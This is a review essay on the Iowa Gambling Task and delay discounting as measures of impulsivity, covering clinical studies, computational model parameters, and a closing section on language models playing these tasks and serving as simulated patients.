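Researchers often treat both tasks as measures of one kind of impulsivity, called impulsive choice. *Effects of Psychopathy on Neurocognitive Domains of Impulsivity* classifies the IGT net score as a measure of impulsive choice, and Kvam and colleagues equate a higher discount rate with greater impulsivity. On this view, giving little weight to later outcomes leads poor IGT players to take the $100 cards despite later penalties, and steep discounters to take $55 today instead of $75 in two months.

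If the view is right, low net scores should come mainly from short-sightedness, and people who score badly on one task should tend to score badly on the other. The evidence for both predictions is mixed.

### Bodily signals and knowledge of the decks

Bechara and the neurologist Antonio Damasio explain IGT performance with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily reactions to past outcomes guide later choices. A heavy loss makes a player's heart beat faster or palms sweat, and the brain links this reaction to the deck that caused it. When the player considers that deck again, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps bring back the reaction, or a trace of it within the brain, which steers the player away. On this account, people with damage to this region don't have this reaction when they consider a deck, which would explain why they kept returning to the bad decks in the 1994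 study.

In 1997, Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues paused the game at intervals to ask players what they knew, and recorded their skin conductance throughout. Healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat more when about to draw from one, before they could explain what was wrong with them. The patients did not develop this anticipatory sweating.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) suspected that the questions had been too vague to reveal what players knew, so they asked players to rate each deck and estimate its results. Players who favored the good decks could nearly always say that these decks were better, and their answers showed this more reliably than their choices did. Conscious knowledge could therefore explain the choices without any bodily signal. The bad decks also carry larger wins and losses, which may be enough to cause the sweating.

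Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in 2005 that their hypothesis doesn't require the knowledge to be unconscious. They added that some patients could say which decks were bad and still chose them, so knowledge alone isn't enough for good play. The reply is reasonable, but it gives up much of what made the 1997 result striking, which was that players' bodies seemed to react to the bad decks before the players knew which decks were bad.

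The best evidence that the IGT can detect something like impulsive choice comes from patients who know which decks are bad and still choose from them. But most clinical studies do not ask players what they know, so a low net score could mean that a player never worked out which decks were bad, or did and chose from them anyway. It could also mean that the player was slow to change their mind about deck B, which looks excellent for the first eight cards in the original order.

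### Healthy players also like deck B

Healthy players prefer decks with rare losses, but the net score does not show this. The 299 adults in *Associations Between Steep Delay Discounting and Punishment Learning* had the same preference. They played deck B more often than deck A, which a simple attraction to large immediate wins cannot explain because both decks pay $100 a card.

Healthy groups also differ in whether they stop preferring deck B. The students in Worthy and colleagues' study preferred it throughout the game, while the healthy Bulgarian adults in *Decision-making in stimulant and opiate addicts in protracted abstinence* (Ahn, Vasilev and colleagues, 2014) gradually came to prefer deck D. A clinical group that kept preferring deck B would therefore look impaired compared with the Bulgarian adults but normal compared with the students.

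Group differences can also be brief. In *Decision Making and Impulsivity in Young Adult Cannabis Users*, 30 cannabis users and 24 controls had similar net scores in the first of three blocks of cards. Controls averaged 14.8 and users −0.3 in the middle block, but the averages were 17.5 and 11.8 in the last block, where the gap was no longer reliable. If the users had simply cared less about later losses, the gap should have lasted. The result fits slower learning better, although the sample was small.

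### Steep discounting in many disorders

There is more evidence linking discounting to clinical problems, and it is more consistent. In 2011, MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues pooled studies of addictive behavior and found that people who met the criteria for an addiction discounted more steeply than controls by about 0.6 standard deviations. *Impulsivity in Gambling Disorder and problem gambling* also reports medium-sized differences between people with gambling disorder and controls on both discounting and decision-making tasks.

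A difference of 0.6 standard deviations helps in comparing groups but is of little use for judging one person. A randomly chosen patient would discount more steeply than a randomly chosen control about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. A cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify about 62 per cent of each group correctly. Bailey, Romeu and Finn (2021), in *The problems with delay discounting*, point out that a short questionnaire on drinking habits identifies 86 per cent of people with alcohol use disorder and 89 per cent of those without it.

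Discounting is even more weakly related to the severity of addiction. Amlung, MacKillop and colleagues (2017) found an average correlation of 0.14, which means that discounting accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance in severity.

Steep discounting also occurs outside addiction. A 2019 meta-analysis by Amlung and colleagues found it in depression, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, borderline personality disorder, bulimia and binge-eating disorder, with average differences from controls of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. People with anorexia discounted less steeply than controls.

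The psychologist Warren Bickel and his colleagues see this breadth as a strength. They describe steep discounting as a "trans-disease process", a mechanism that many disorders share. Bailey and colleagues answer that a core mechanism should be strongly related to the disorders, and that these relationships are uniformly weak. Steep discounting could also have different causes in different disorders. Poor self-control is a plausible explanation in addiction but a less obvious one in depression, where people may discount the future because it looks bleak to them.

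Data cleaning may also affect the results. Many researchers discard participants whose indifference points do not fall steadily with delay, and Bailey and colleagues cite a review in which this removed close to a fifth of the data in a typical study. Erratic answers may be more common among patients, so the remaining patients may not represent the group. The rule also removes people who do not fit the hyperbolic model, which makes the model look better than it is.

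### Cause, consequence or response to circumstances

Steep discounting could lead people into addiction, since someone who gives little weight to later harm has less reason to avoid a drug. *Associations Between Steep Delay Discounting and Punishment Learning* reports that longitudinal studies and animal experiments are consistent with this. But Bailey and colleagues note that the often-cited longitudinal studies found only modest associations with later drug use. Heavy drug use could also make discounting steeper.

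Comparing users with their siblings is one way to separate these explanations. Kim, Psederska and colleagues (2025), in *Computational risk profiles of impulsive decision-making for substance use disorders*, tested 656 people in Bulgaria: 157 with a history of opioid dependence, 140 with a history of stimulant dependence, 119 siblings without any dependence, and 240 controls. Both user groups had higher discount rates than the controls, but the siblings did not. Most of the former users had been abstinent for over a year, so intoxication and withdrawal are unlikely to be the whole explanation for their higher rates.

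This result fits the idea that drug use steepens discounting, but it doesn't rule out that steep discounting leads to addiction. The study included only siblings who had not become dependent. If steep discounting does lead to addiction, these are the family members least likely to discount steeply.

Kim and colleagues also report steeper discounting among the siblings on the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which people wait a few seconds for a larger or smaller bet to appear. But the intervals they print for the siblings are negative, which would normally mean less discounting, and are more than ten times as far from zero as those for the users. This is probably a misprint, so the finding is hard to use.

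A high discount rate can also be a reasonable response to the risk that a reward never arrives. Someone who puts that risk at 30 per cent would value $100 in 30 days at $70, and so appear to have a k of 0.014, even if they did not mind waiting. Steep discounting may also be adaptive where mortality is high. One large study cited by Bailey and colleagues found that the already weak correlations between discounting and measures of thinking ability and personality shrank further after adjusting for income and education.

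Discounting can also change with the setting. In a pre-registered experiment, 30 regular gamblers discounted more steeply in a slot-machine venue than in a café, with the order of the settings varied between people. A single discount rate mixes what Díaz-López, Lozano and colleagues (2026) call trait impulsivity, a relatively stable disposition, with state impulsivity, which varies with context, intoxication or withdrawal.

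The most direct test of whether discounting causes drug use would be to lower people's discount rates and see whether they use fewer drugs. Researchers can lower the rates. One review covers 92 studies of ways to do it, and in one experiment, working memory training reduced discounting among stimulant users. Bailey and colleagues argue that such experiments rarely test the causal claim fully. If discounting causes drug use, the people whose discounting falls most should also cut their drug use most, and a difference between the trained and untrained groups cannot show this.

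### What the model parameters add

Fitting models is useful because similar scores can have different causes, as Yechiam and colleagues argued for ten IGT studies. Ahn and colleagues tested this in 38 former amphetamine users, 43 former heroin users and 48 controls. Bulgaria suited the study because dependence on several drugs at once was relatively uncommon there. On average, the former users had last met the criteria for dependence almost three years earlier.

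The heroin users' net score was about 2.8 points lower than the controls' in each block of 20 cards. The amphetamine users did slightly worse than the controls, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference narrowly included zero. The two user groups did not differ in net score, and both favored deck B throughout. However, the models explained the two groups' choices differently. The table shows the average loss aversion in each group.

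| Model | Controls | Amphetamine users | Heroin users |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPP | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| PVL-Decay | 1.26 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| PVL-Delta | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.06 |

Heroin users had credibly lower loss aversion than controls in all three models. In VPP, the 95 per cent interval for the difference was 0.2 to 1.2. Taken literally, the estimates imply that heroin users hardly minded losing. For a control with the group's average VPP parameters, a net loss of $1,150 from deck B takes away 2.5 times as much value as a $100 win adds. For a heroin user with that group's average parameters, the loss takes away only 0.07 times as much value as the win adds.

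Agreement between the three models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they use the same choices and the same utility formula. With an outcome sensitivity of 0.5 and the original payoffs, that formula makes deck B more attractive than deck D whenever loss aversion is below about 1.3. The models therefore represent a preference for deck B mainly through low loss aversion, so "reduced loss aversion" may partly restate the choices it is supposed to explain. This would also explain the odd result in the table that two of the models estimate that healthy people care less about losses than about gains.

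Heroin users also had higher learning rates and lower choice consistency than controls under the two models that use the delta rule, VPP and PVL-Delta. The product of the two parameters, which can be estimated better from 100 cards than either one alone, was roughly three times as high for heroin users as for controls under both models. This rough calculation from the group averages suggests that each new card changed heroin users' next choice more.

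The evidence for a distinct profile in amphetamine users is weak. Their average outcome sensitivity was higher than the controls' under PVL-Decay (0.31 against 0.05) but lower under the other two models. Under VPP, which fitted the choices best, there was no credible difference between the two groups on any parameter, although VPP also had the worst parameter recovery in simulations.

The strength of the evidence for a group difference also depends on the statistical test. For the outcome sensitivity of amphetamine users under PVL-Decay, the 95 per cent interval for the group difference had a lower bound of about zero, but a t-test on individual estimates gave a p-value of about 0.00000002. Ahn and colleagues had fitted each group separately, which makes such t-tests much too confident, as described earlier. They used the same individual estimates to check that age, IQ and education did not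 explain the differences. This matters because the heroin users were on average five years older than the controls.

The same problem may affect *Modulation of dlPFC function and decision-making capacity by repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation*, which compares people with methamphetamine addiction and controls under VPP. In t-tests on individual estimates, the users' learning rate was 2.8 standard deviations higher than the controls' and their choice consistency was 3.8 standard deviations lower. Differences this large would leave almost no overlap between the groups, which is implausible for estimates from a single IGT game. The direction of the differences may still be right, but their size is probably exaggerated.

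### Losses and repetition in a larger sample

Haines and colleagues used ORL, a model without a loss aversion parameter, and found reduced sensitivity to losses in heroin users. Kim and colleagues then fitted ORL to their larger sample. They recruited from the same long-running project in Sofia as the 2014 study, so some participants may be in both samples. The table gives the 95 per cent intervals for the difference between each user group and the controls.

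| ORL parameter | Opioid users minus controls | Stimulant users minus controls |
|---|---|---|
| Win-frequency weight βF | −1.24 to −0.17 | −1.32 to −0.30 |
| Perseverance weight βP | 0.15 to 2.83 | −0.26 to 2.42 |
| Perseverance decay K | 0.55 to 1.26 | 0.17 to 1.02 |
| Punishment learning rate | −0.032 to −0.001 | No credible difference |

The lower punishment learning rate in opioid users agrees with the earlier finding of reduced loss aversion, but the interval for the difference only just excludes zero. Kim and colleagues compared 17 parameters from four tasks in two user groups, which makes 34 comparisons, so one or two intervals would exclude zero by chance alone. The result deserves some weight because they predicted it beforehand, but it needs confirmation in a new group of people.

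The differences in βF and K are clearer. Both user groups gave less weight to how often a deck won (βF), and their tendency to repeat choices depended on fewer past draws (K). Neither parameter measures a preference for immediate rewards, so the IGT results that most clearly separate users from controls have little to do with impulsive choice in the usual sense.

Kim and colleagues report that the siblings shared these patterns, and that the siblings of opioid users also shared the reduced sensitivity to losses. They suggest that the patterns may be endophenotypes, inherited traits that make a disorder more likely. Age could also explain the similarity in the opioid families, since the users and their siblings averaged about 34 years old and the controls averaged 27. Siblings also grow up in the same household, so a shared trait need not be genetic.

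### How far the two tasks agree

In several studies, the same people did both tasks. *Associations Between Steep Delay Discounting and Punishment Learning* cites four. Steep discounters did worse on the IGT in two of them, one with cocaine-dependent adults and one with adolescents, while the other two found little or no relationship. In another experiment, stimulating the left prefrontal cortex through the skull improved IGT performance and made discounting less steep.

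In the study's sample of 299 parents, the correlation between log k and IGT earnings was −0.18. Steeper discounters tended to earn less, but discounting accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in earnings. Noise in both measures weakens any correlation between them. If discounting has a reliability of 0.67 and the IGT score one of 0.37, as in the retest studies described earlier, the correlation between the underlying traits would be about −0.36, and they would still share only 13 per cent of their variation.

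The link may involve the punishment learning rate, which had a correlation of −0.40 with log k in the joint model (interval −0.52 to −0.29). In the model, a tenfold higher discount rate goes with a punishment learning rate about a quarter lower. Log k had no credible link with the reward learning rate, but the task measured that parameter poorly.

The punishment result held when the researchers removed one parent from each couple, but a weaker link between steep discounting and a lower weight on win frequency did not hold. When they fitted the two tasks separately, the associations were weaker but in the same direction.

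Steep discounters may therefore react less to losses, react less to feedback in general, or be less attentive. The model predicted their IGT choices slightly less accurately than other people's, with a correlation of −0.19 between log k and accuracy, as one would expect if some of them were answering carelessly. A task in which ignoring losses improves performance would help separate these explanations, because steep discounters who are specifically insensitive to losses should do better on it than other people, while inattentive ones should not.

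Kvam and colleagues (2021) built a similar joint model of delay discounting and the Cambridge Gambling Task. In that task, players guess which of two colors hides a token and then bet on their guess. The possible bets appear one at a time, in increasing or decreasing order, so a player who cannot wait takes an early one. The study found two kinds of impulsivity, impulsive choice and impulsive action, rather than a single trait underlying both tasks. The two kinds related differently to heroin and amphetamine use. Waiting seconds for a bet therefore seems to require a different ability from waiting months for money.

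### One trait or several

Justin Strickland and Matthew Johnson (2021) argue that psychologists should abandon impulsivity as a construct, meaning a single hidden quality that many tests are supposed to measure. They point out that questionnaires, discounting tasks and tests of stopping an action correlate only weakly with one another. They also object to the negative judgment the word carries, and recommend naming the specific behavior instead, such as delay discounting.

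Studies that group related measures mostly support separating impulsive choice from other forms of impulsivity. *The latent structure of impulsivity*, with 1,252 young adults, distinguishes impulsive choice, impulsive action and impulsive personality traits. In *Genetic influences on suicide attempt in adolescence*, two discounting tasks formed their own factor, apart from self-reported impulsivity and a test of stopping an action. *Core components of emotional impulsivity* puts the discount rate in its own category, apart from action, emotion and attention.

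Part of this separation may come from the format of the tests. Scores on two tasks that both involve money and delays will correlate more with each other than with questionnaire scores, even if all three measure one trait. Noise further lowers the correlations between tasks.

Genetic evidence is less open to the second objection, because random measurement error makes a genetic correlation less precise without pushing it toward zero. *The Latent Genetic Structure of Impulsivity and Its Relation to Internalizing Psychopathology* used genetic results from up to 22,861 people and found that delay discounting was distinct from five factors based on impulsivity questionnaires.

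Chamberlain, Stochl and colleagues (2017), in *Latent traits of impulsivity and compulsivity*, instead found support for a general impulsivity trait. They combined psychiatric symptoms, personality questionnaires and cognitive tests from 576 adults. Two related traits, impulsivity and compulsivity, fitted the data better than a single trait of disinhibition. Even so, each task may capture only a small part of the general trait, and a discount rate or an IGT score would then be a poor substitute for it.

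Even discounting may not be a single trait. Bailey and colleagues cite work in which people's discount rates for five kinds of reward did not fit a single factor. They recommend studying choices more like those that cause trouble in real life. In one such study, students decided whether to go to a party and drink there, sometimes with a test the next day. Students with antisocial traits were more likely to ignore the reasons for staying away.

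## Fitting the same models to language models and simulated patients

Researchers have begun to apply these equations to language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions and follow instructions. Some treat a language model as a participant. They have it play the IGT or answer discounting questions, then fit its choices with the same model they would use for a person. Others use a language model to help simulate a person, such as a heroin user, so they can try out ideas about treatment on the simulation.

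### Language models playing the IGT

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave an 80-round version of the IGT to 120 young adults and to five language models, each of which played 120 games. Treasure chests with new payoffs replaced the decks. Two chests were still bad and two good, and the bad pair and the good pair each had one chest with frequent losses and one with rare losses. Before every choice, the prompt listed all earlier choices and their outcomes.

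All five language models outscored the people. Li and colleagues then fitted PVL-Decay, which combines the prospect utility with the decay rule, to the choices of both the models and the people. The table gives the average parameters and the share of the last ten choices that went to the good chests.

| Player | "Learning rate" A | Choice consistency c | Outcome sensitivity α | Loss aversion λ | Good chests at the end |
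|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 97% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 97% |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.49 | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 97% |

Under the decay rule, A is a retention rate, so higher values mean slower forgetting. An outcome from ten rounds ago keeps 3 per cent of its weight for the average person and 80 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues correctly link a high A to reliance on accumulated outcomes, but they also write that people weighted recent and past outcomes more evenly than the language models did, which is the opposite of what their equation implies.

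The difference in A may come from the test more than from the players. The people had to remember what each chest had paid, while the language models received a complete written record every round. The decay rule also tends to produce a retention rate near 1 for any player who finds a good option and stays with it, because the rule mixes an option's worth with how often the player has chosen it. For such a player, A and choice consistency also trade off.

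People and the language models differ most clearly in outcome sensitivity. Doubling a win raises its subjective value by about 25 per cent for the average person and 93 per cent for GPT-4o. The language models' subjective values were therefore close to the actual payoffs, which would lead them to the good chests.

The evidence on loss aversion is weaker. Li and colleagues report that every language model except GPT-4o was more loss-averse than people, but Claude's average was only 1.17, against 1.10 for people. The difference was significant because the human estimates were skewed, with a median of 0.59. For every language model except Gemini, the 120 estimates were also almost identical. Claude's had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with 1.15 for people. Tests that treat one program's repeated games as 120 separate participants overstate the strength of the evidence, because the games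 don't sample different individuals.

Li and colleagues varied GPT-4o's prompt in 19 ways, including asking it to play people of different ages and ethnicities, and it still favored the good chest with rare losses. This suggests that describing different kinds of people in a prompt may not be enough to simulate them.

They also gave the language models the Cambridge Gambling Task, where most of them barely changed their bets as the odds improved. In people, this pattern is associated with addiction and depression, but there is no reason to interpret it that way in a language model. The same caution applies to interpreting the language models' PVL parameters.

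Newer models have superseded all five of the language models in this study, so the estimates describe systems from 2024 and early 2025.

### Discounting questions for language models

Discounting questions are easy to put to a language model because each one fits in a sentence. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, and used their choices to estimate how large the later sum had to be at each delay to be worth as much as the $1,000. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve fitted them badly. Larger models' answers were generally closer to a hyperbola. But the analysis excluded models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so the results describe only the remaining models.

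*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) suggests that the filter matters. Its questions used delayed rewards of about $25, $55 and $85, similar to those in the Monetary Choice Questionnaire. For most of the models tested, including several that reason at length before answering, the chance of waiting did not rise with the reward and fall with the delay in the orderly way that discounting requires. Software would still return a k for such answers, but the value would mean little as a measure of discounting.

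*EconEvals* (2025) deals with this by reporting both the annual interest rate that best explains a model's choices and a score for how reliably the choices follow it. The model chooses for a user between $100 now and a sum X after a time T. At an interest rate r, the two options are worth the same when X = 100·exp(rT), so r is an exponential discount rate. A rate of 10 per cent a year is about 0.00027 per day, which lies between the two lowest toss-up rates in the Monetary Choice Questionnaire.

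Another test in *EconEvals* states the user's interest rate in the prompt and checks whether the model's choices follow it. This distinguishes a model that prefers to wait from one that can't do the calculation. *EconEvals* reports results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but newer models have replaced both, as well as GPT-4o.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) points out that other kinds of function may describe AI agents better than human discounting curves do, and recommends checking that a fitted curve is stable across contexts before comparing it with people's.

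### Training a language model on people's choices

Researchers can also train a network to predict people's choices. In an early example, Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020) trained a small network on the IGT choices of the 617 healthy people described earlier, reported in *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*. It predicted individual choices better than a standard statistical forecast, with a mean squared error of 0.011 against 0.015. But its input was only the player's earlier choices, not the wins and losses, so it could learn habits and trends but not reactions to a particular loss.

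Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) applied the idea on a much larger scale in *Centaur*. They continued training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants. They used 90 per cent of the participants for training and the rest for testing. The table converts their results into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person actually made.

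| Task | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGT | 41% | 37% | 31% | 25% |
| Money now or later | 65% | 48% | 52% | 50% |

The cognitive model for the IGT was a delta-rule model with extra terms for repetition, and the one for delay discounting was the hyperbolic model. Binz and colleagues gave each model a single set of parameters for all participants, which put both at a disadvantage. The hyperbolic model used the same k for every new person, while Centaur could infer how patient someone was from their earlier answers in the transcript.

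Another of their analyses suggests this explains much of the gap. When Centaur had to predict each answer in an intertemporal choice experiment without seeing the others, it did only as well as the cognitive models. A fairer test would estimate k from a person's first answers and then compare the two models on the remaining ones.

As in the comparisons of IGT models, predicting the next choice is easier than playing a whole game. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play a task in which the better of two options switches halfway through. In some runs, it kept choosing the option that had been better before the switch. It also failed to reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left, although Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration on the same task.

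Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the task instructions from Centaur's input or replaced them with an instruction to always give the same answer. On all four tasks they tried, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did, although less well than with the original instructions. This suggests that Centaur relies partly on patterns in the sequence of answers, such as people's tendency to repeat their answers. Neither the IGT nor delay discounting was among the four tasks.

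*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behavior without proposing a mechanism. Centaur has no learning rate or discount rate for a psychiatrist to compare between patients and controls. It may still help researchers find theories with such parameters. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from experiments on Centaur's simulated participants, and some of these theories carried over to experiments with people.

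### Building a simulated patient

In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Binz and Schulz (2022) simulated patients by limiting how much information a neural network could use to store its learning strategy. They trained networks on many four-option games with random payoffs and then tested them on the IGT. Networks with a tighter limit chose the bad decks more often, as the patients with ventromedial damage had. However, most ways of weakening a learner would make it play worse, so the result doesn't show that a similar limit caused the patients' choices.

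BioLLMAgent, the system that Zuo and colleagues presented in March 2026, instead combines a fitted model with a language model:

1. The researchers fit ORL to the IGT choices of 350 people in six datasets. These include the amphetamine and heroin users from the 2014 study in Bulgaria, and the rest are healthy.
2. They give a language model a role and have it work through the IGT, stating a probability for each deck on every trial.
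3. They average those probabilities over the game, subtract the mean and rescale the result. This gives one fixed preference Π for each deck, which does not change during the simulation.
4. On every trial of the simulation, they combine this preference with the value that ORL has learned so far:

U = (1 − ω)·U_ORL + ω·Π

The weight ω is 0.25, so three-quarters of each deck's value comes from ORL. The softmax rule then picks a deck, and ORL updates its estimates from the outcome before the next trial.

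Zuo and colleagues checked whether the combination still behaved like ORL by telling the language model to choose uniformly. BioLLMAgent's predictions and those of plain ORL had an average correlation of 0.97 with GPT-4o and 0.95 with DeepSeek-V3. This close match follows almost directly from the formula. If the language model gives every deck a probability of 25 per cent, Π is zero for all four decks and U is 0.75 times the ORL value. The simulated player learns exactly as before but chooses a little more randomly. In the earlier ORL example, the chance of returning to deck B after its large loss would fall from 62 to 52 per cent.

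The correlation can also stay high when choices shift. When Zuo and colleagues added distracting instructions, GPT-4o's influence shifted the share of good choices by about 9 percentage points, yet the correlation was still 0.96. The correlation measures agreement between two simulations, so it is not separate evidence that BioLLMAgent behaves like people.

The parameters remained identifiable for weights ω up to 0.3, but identifiability degraded above that because experience has less influence on the choices as ω rises. At ω = 1, the choices contain no information about the ORL parameters. The recovery results described earlier therefore apply only when the language model's share is small.

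Zuo and colleagues suggest that ω could one day be estimated for each patient to measure how much the patient relies on outside guidance. That would create a new ridge, because with a neutral preference, choices depend only on the product of 1 − ω and choice consistency. A patient who relied on guidance would look the same as one who chose erratically.

The two smaller language models did not follow the instruction to choose uniformly. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, put almost all its probability on one deck with or without the instruction, and Gemma 3, with 27 billion, also stayed far from uniform. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 came close. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the system needs models with more than 70 billion parameters, but two small models are weak evidence for a threshold. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the newer small ones may follow instructions better.

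### Swapping in discounting, therapy and social networks

Zuo and colleagues also replaced ORL with the hyperbolic discounting model and kept the rest of the system. They took the parameter values from published studies instead of fitting them to choices, and reported no parameter recovery for this version. The simulated clinical groups waited less often than the healthy group, but this follows from the discount rates used in the simulation. The test shows that researchers can swap one model for another, but it doesn't show that the system can identify anyone's k or β.

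The therapy simulation gave the language model principles from cognitive behavioral therapy, including the idea that large immediate rewards often hide long-term costs. That idea closely matches the winning strategy in the IGT. A language model that follows it will favor decks C and D, and the formula adds that preference to their values on every trial. The simulated players therefore chose better, and the simulated drug users, who had more room to improve, improved the most. Zuo and colleagues state that this is not evidence that therapy works.

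They then linked 100 simulated players in a social network and compared ways of delivering such guidance. Their "health score" is the net score plus 100, divided by 200, which equals the share of cards drawn from the good decks.

| Strategy | Players who received guidance | Average health score |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0.70 |
| The 20 best-connected players | 20 | 0.63 |
| The 20 worst players | 20 | 0.75 |
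| Community education | 100 | 0.95 |

Zuo and colleagues highlight the advantage of community education, which reached five times as many players as the targeted strategies. Treating the 20 worst players raised the average by 0.05, and treating all 100 raised it by 0.25. The gain per treated player was the same, so the simulation gives no reason to think that community education is more effective per person. It also provides no evidence about real patients, and Zuo and colleagues present the results only as a source of hypotheses.

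### When the training text describes the task

A language model's training text probably includes many papers about both tasks. This is called data contamination, and it can affect the results because the model may use those papers to find the right answer or to imitate what people typically do.

Li and colleagues tried to prevent the first problem by using new wording and payoffs and varying the order of the options, so a language model can't rely on C and D being the good decks. But their prompt kept the loan of 2,000 and a hint that some options are worse than others. A language model that linked these to the IGT could still apply the rule that decks with large wins lose money overall.

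The risk is greater in BioLLMAgent, whose prompt names the Iowa Gambling Task and its decks A to D. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that the language model chose the good decks only about 70 to 75 per cent of the time, when it could have reached 95 per cent. Partial knowledge of the task could produce the same figure. They also point to the discounting test, but papers on discounting are just as likely to be in the training text.

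Imitating typical human behavior is harder to detect because it looks like success. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a language model chose repeatedly between 20 cents in four weeks and a decreasing sum in one week. It switched to waiting when the earlier sum fell from 17 to 16 cents, which implies a k of about 0.009 to 0.013 per day, a plausible value for a person. The model cited "hyperbolic discounting" when asked to explain the switch, so a hyperbolic curve from such a model may reflect what psychologists have written about people.

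Binz and colleagues found no sign that Llama's original training text included their transcripts. They checked by measuring how quickly the text of each experiment became predictable. The model is therefore less likely to have memorized the transcripts, but its training text may still have described the tasks and their usual results.

A more direct check for the IGT would be to make A and B the good decks and look at the choices before the first outcome. A model without prior knowledge should have no preference at that point, while one that relies on the published version should lean toward C and D.
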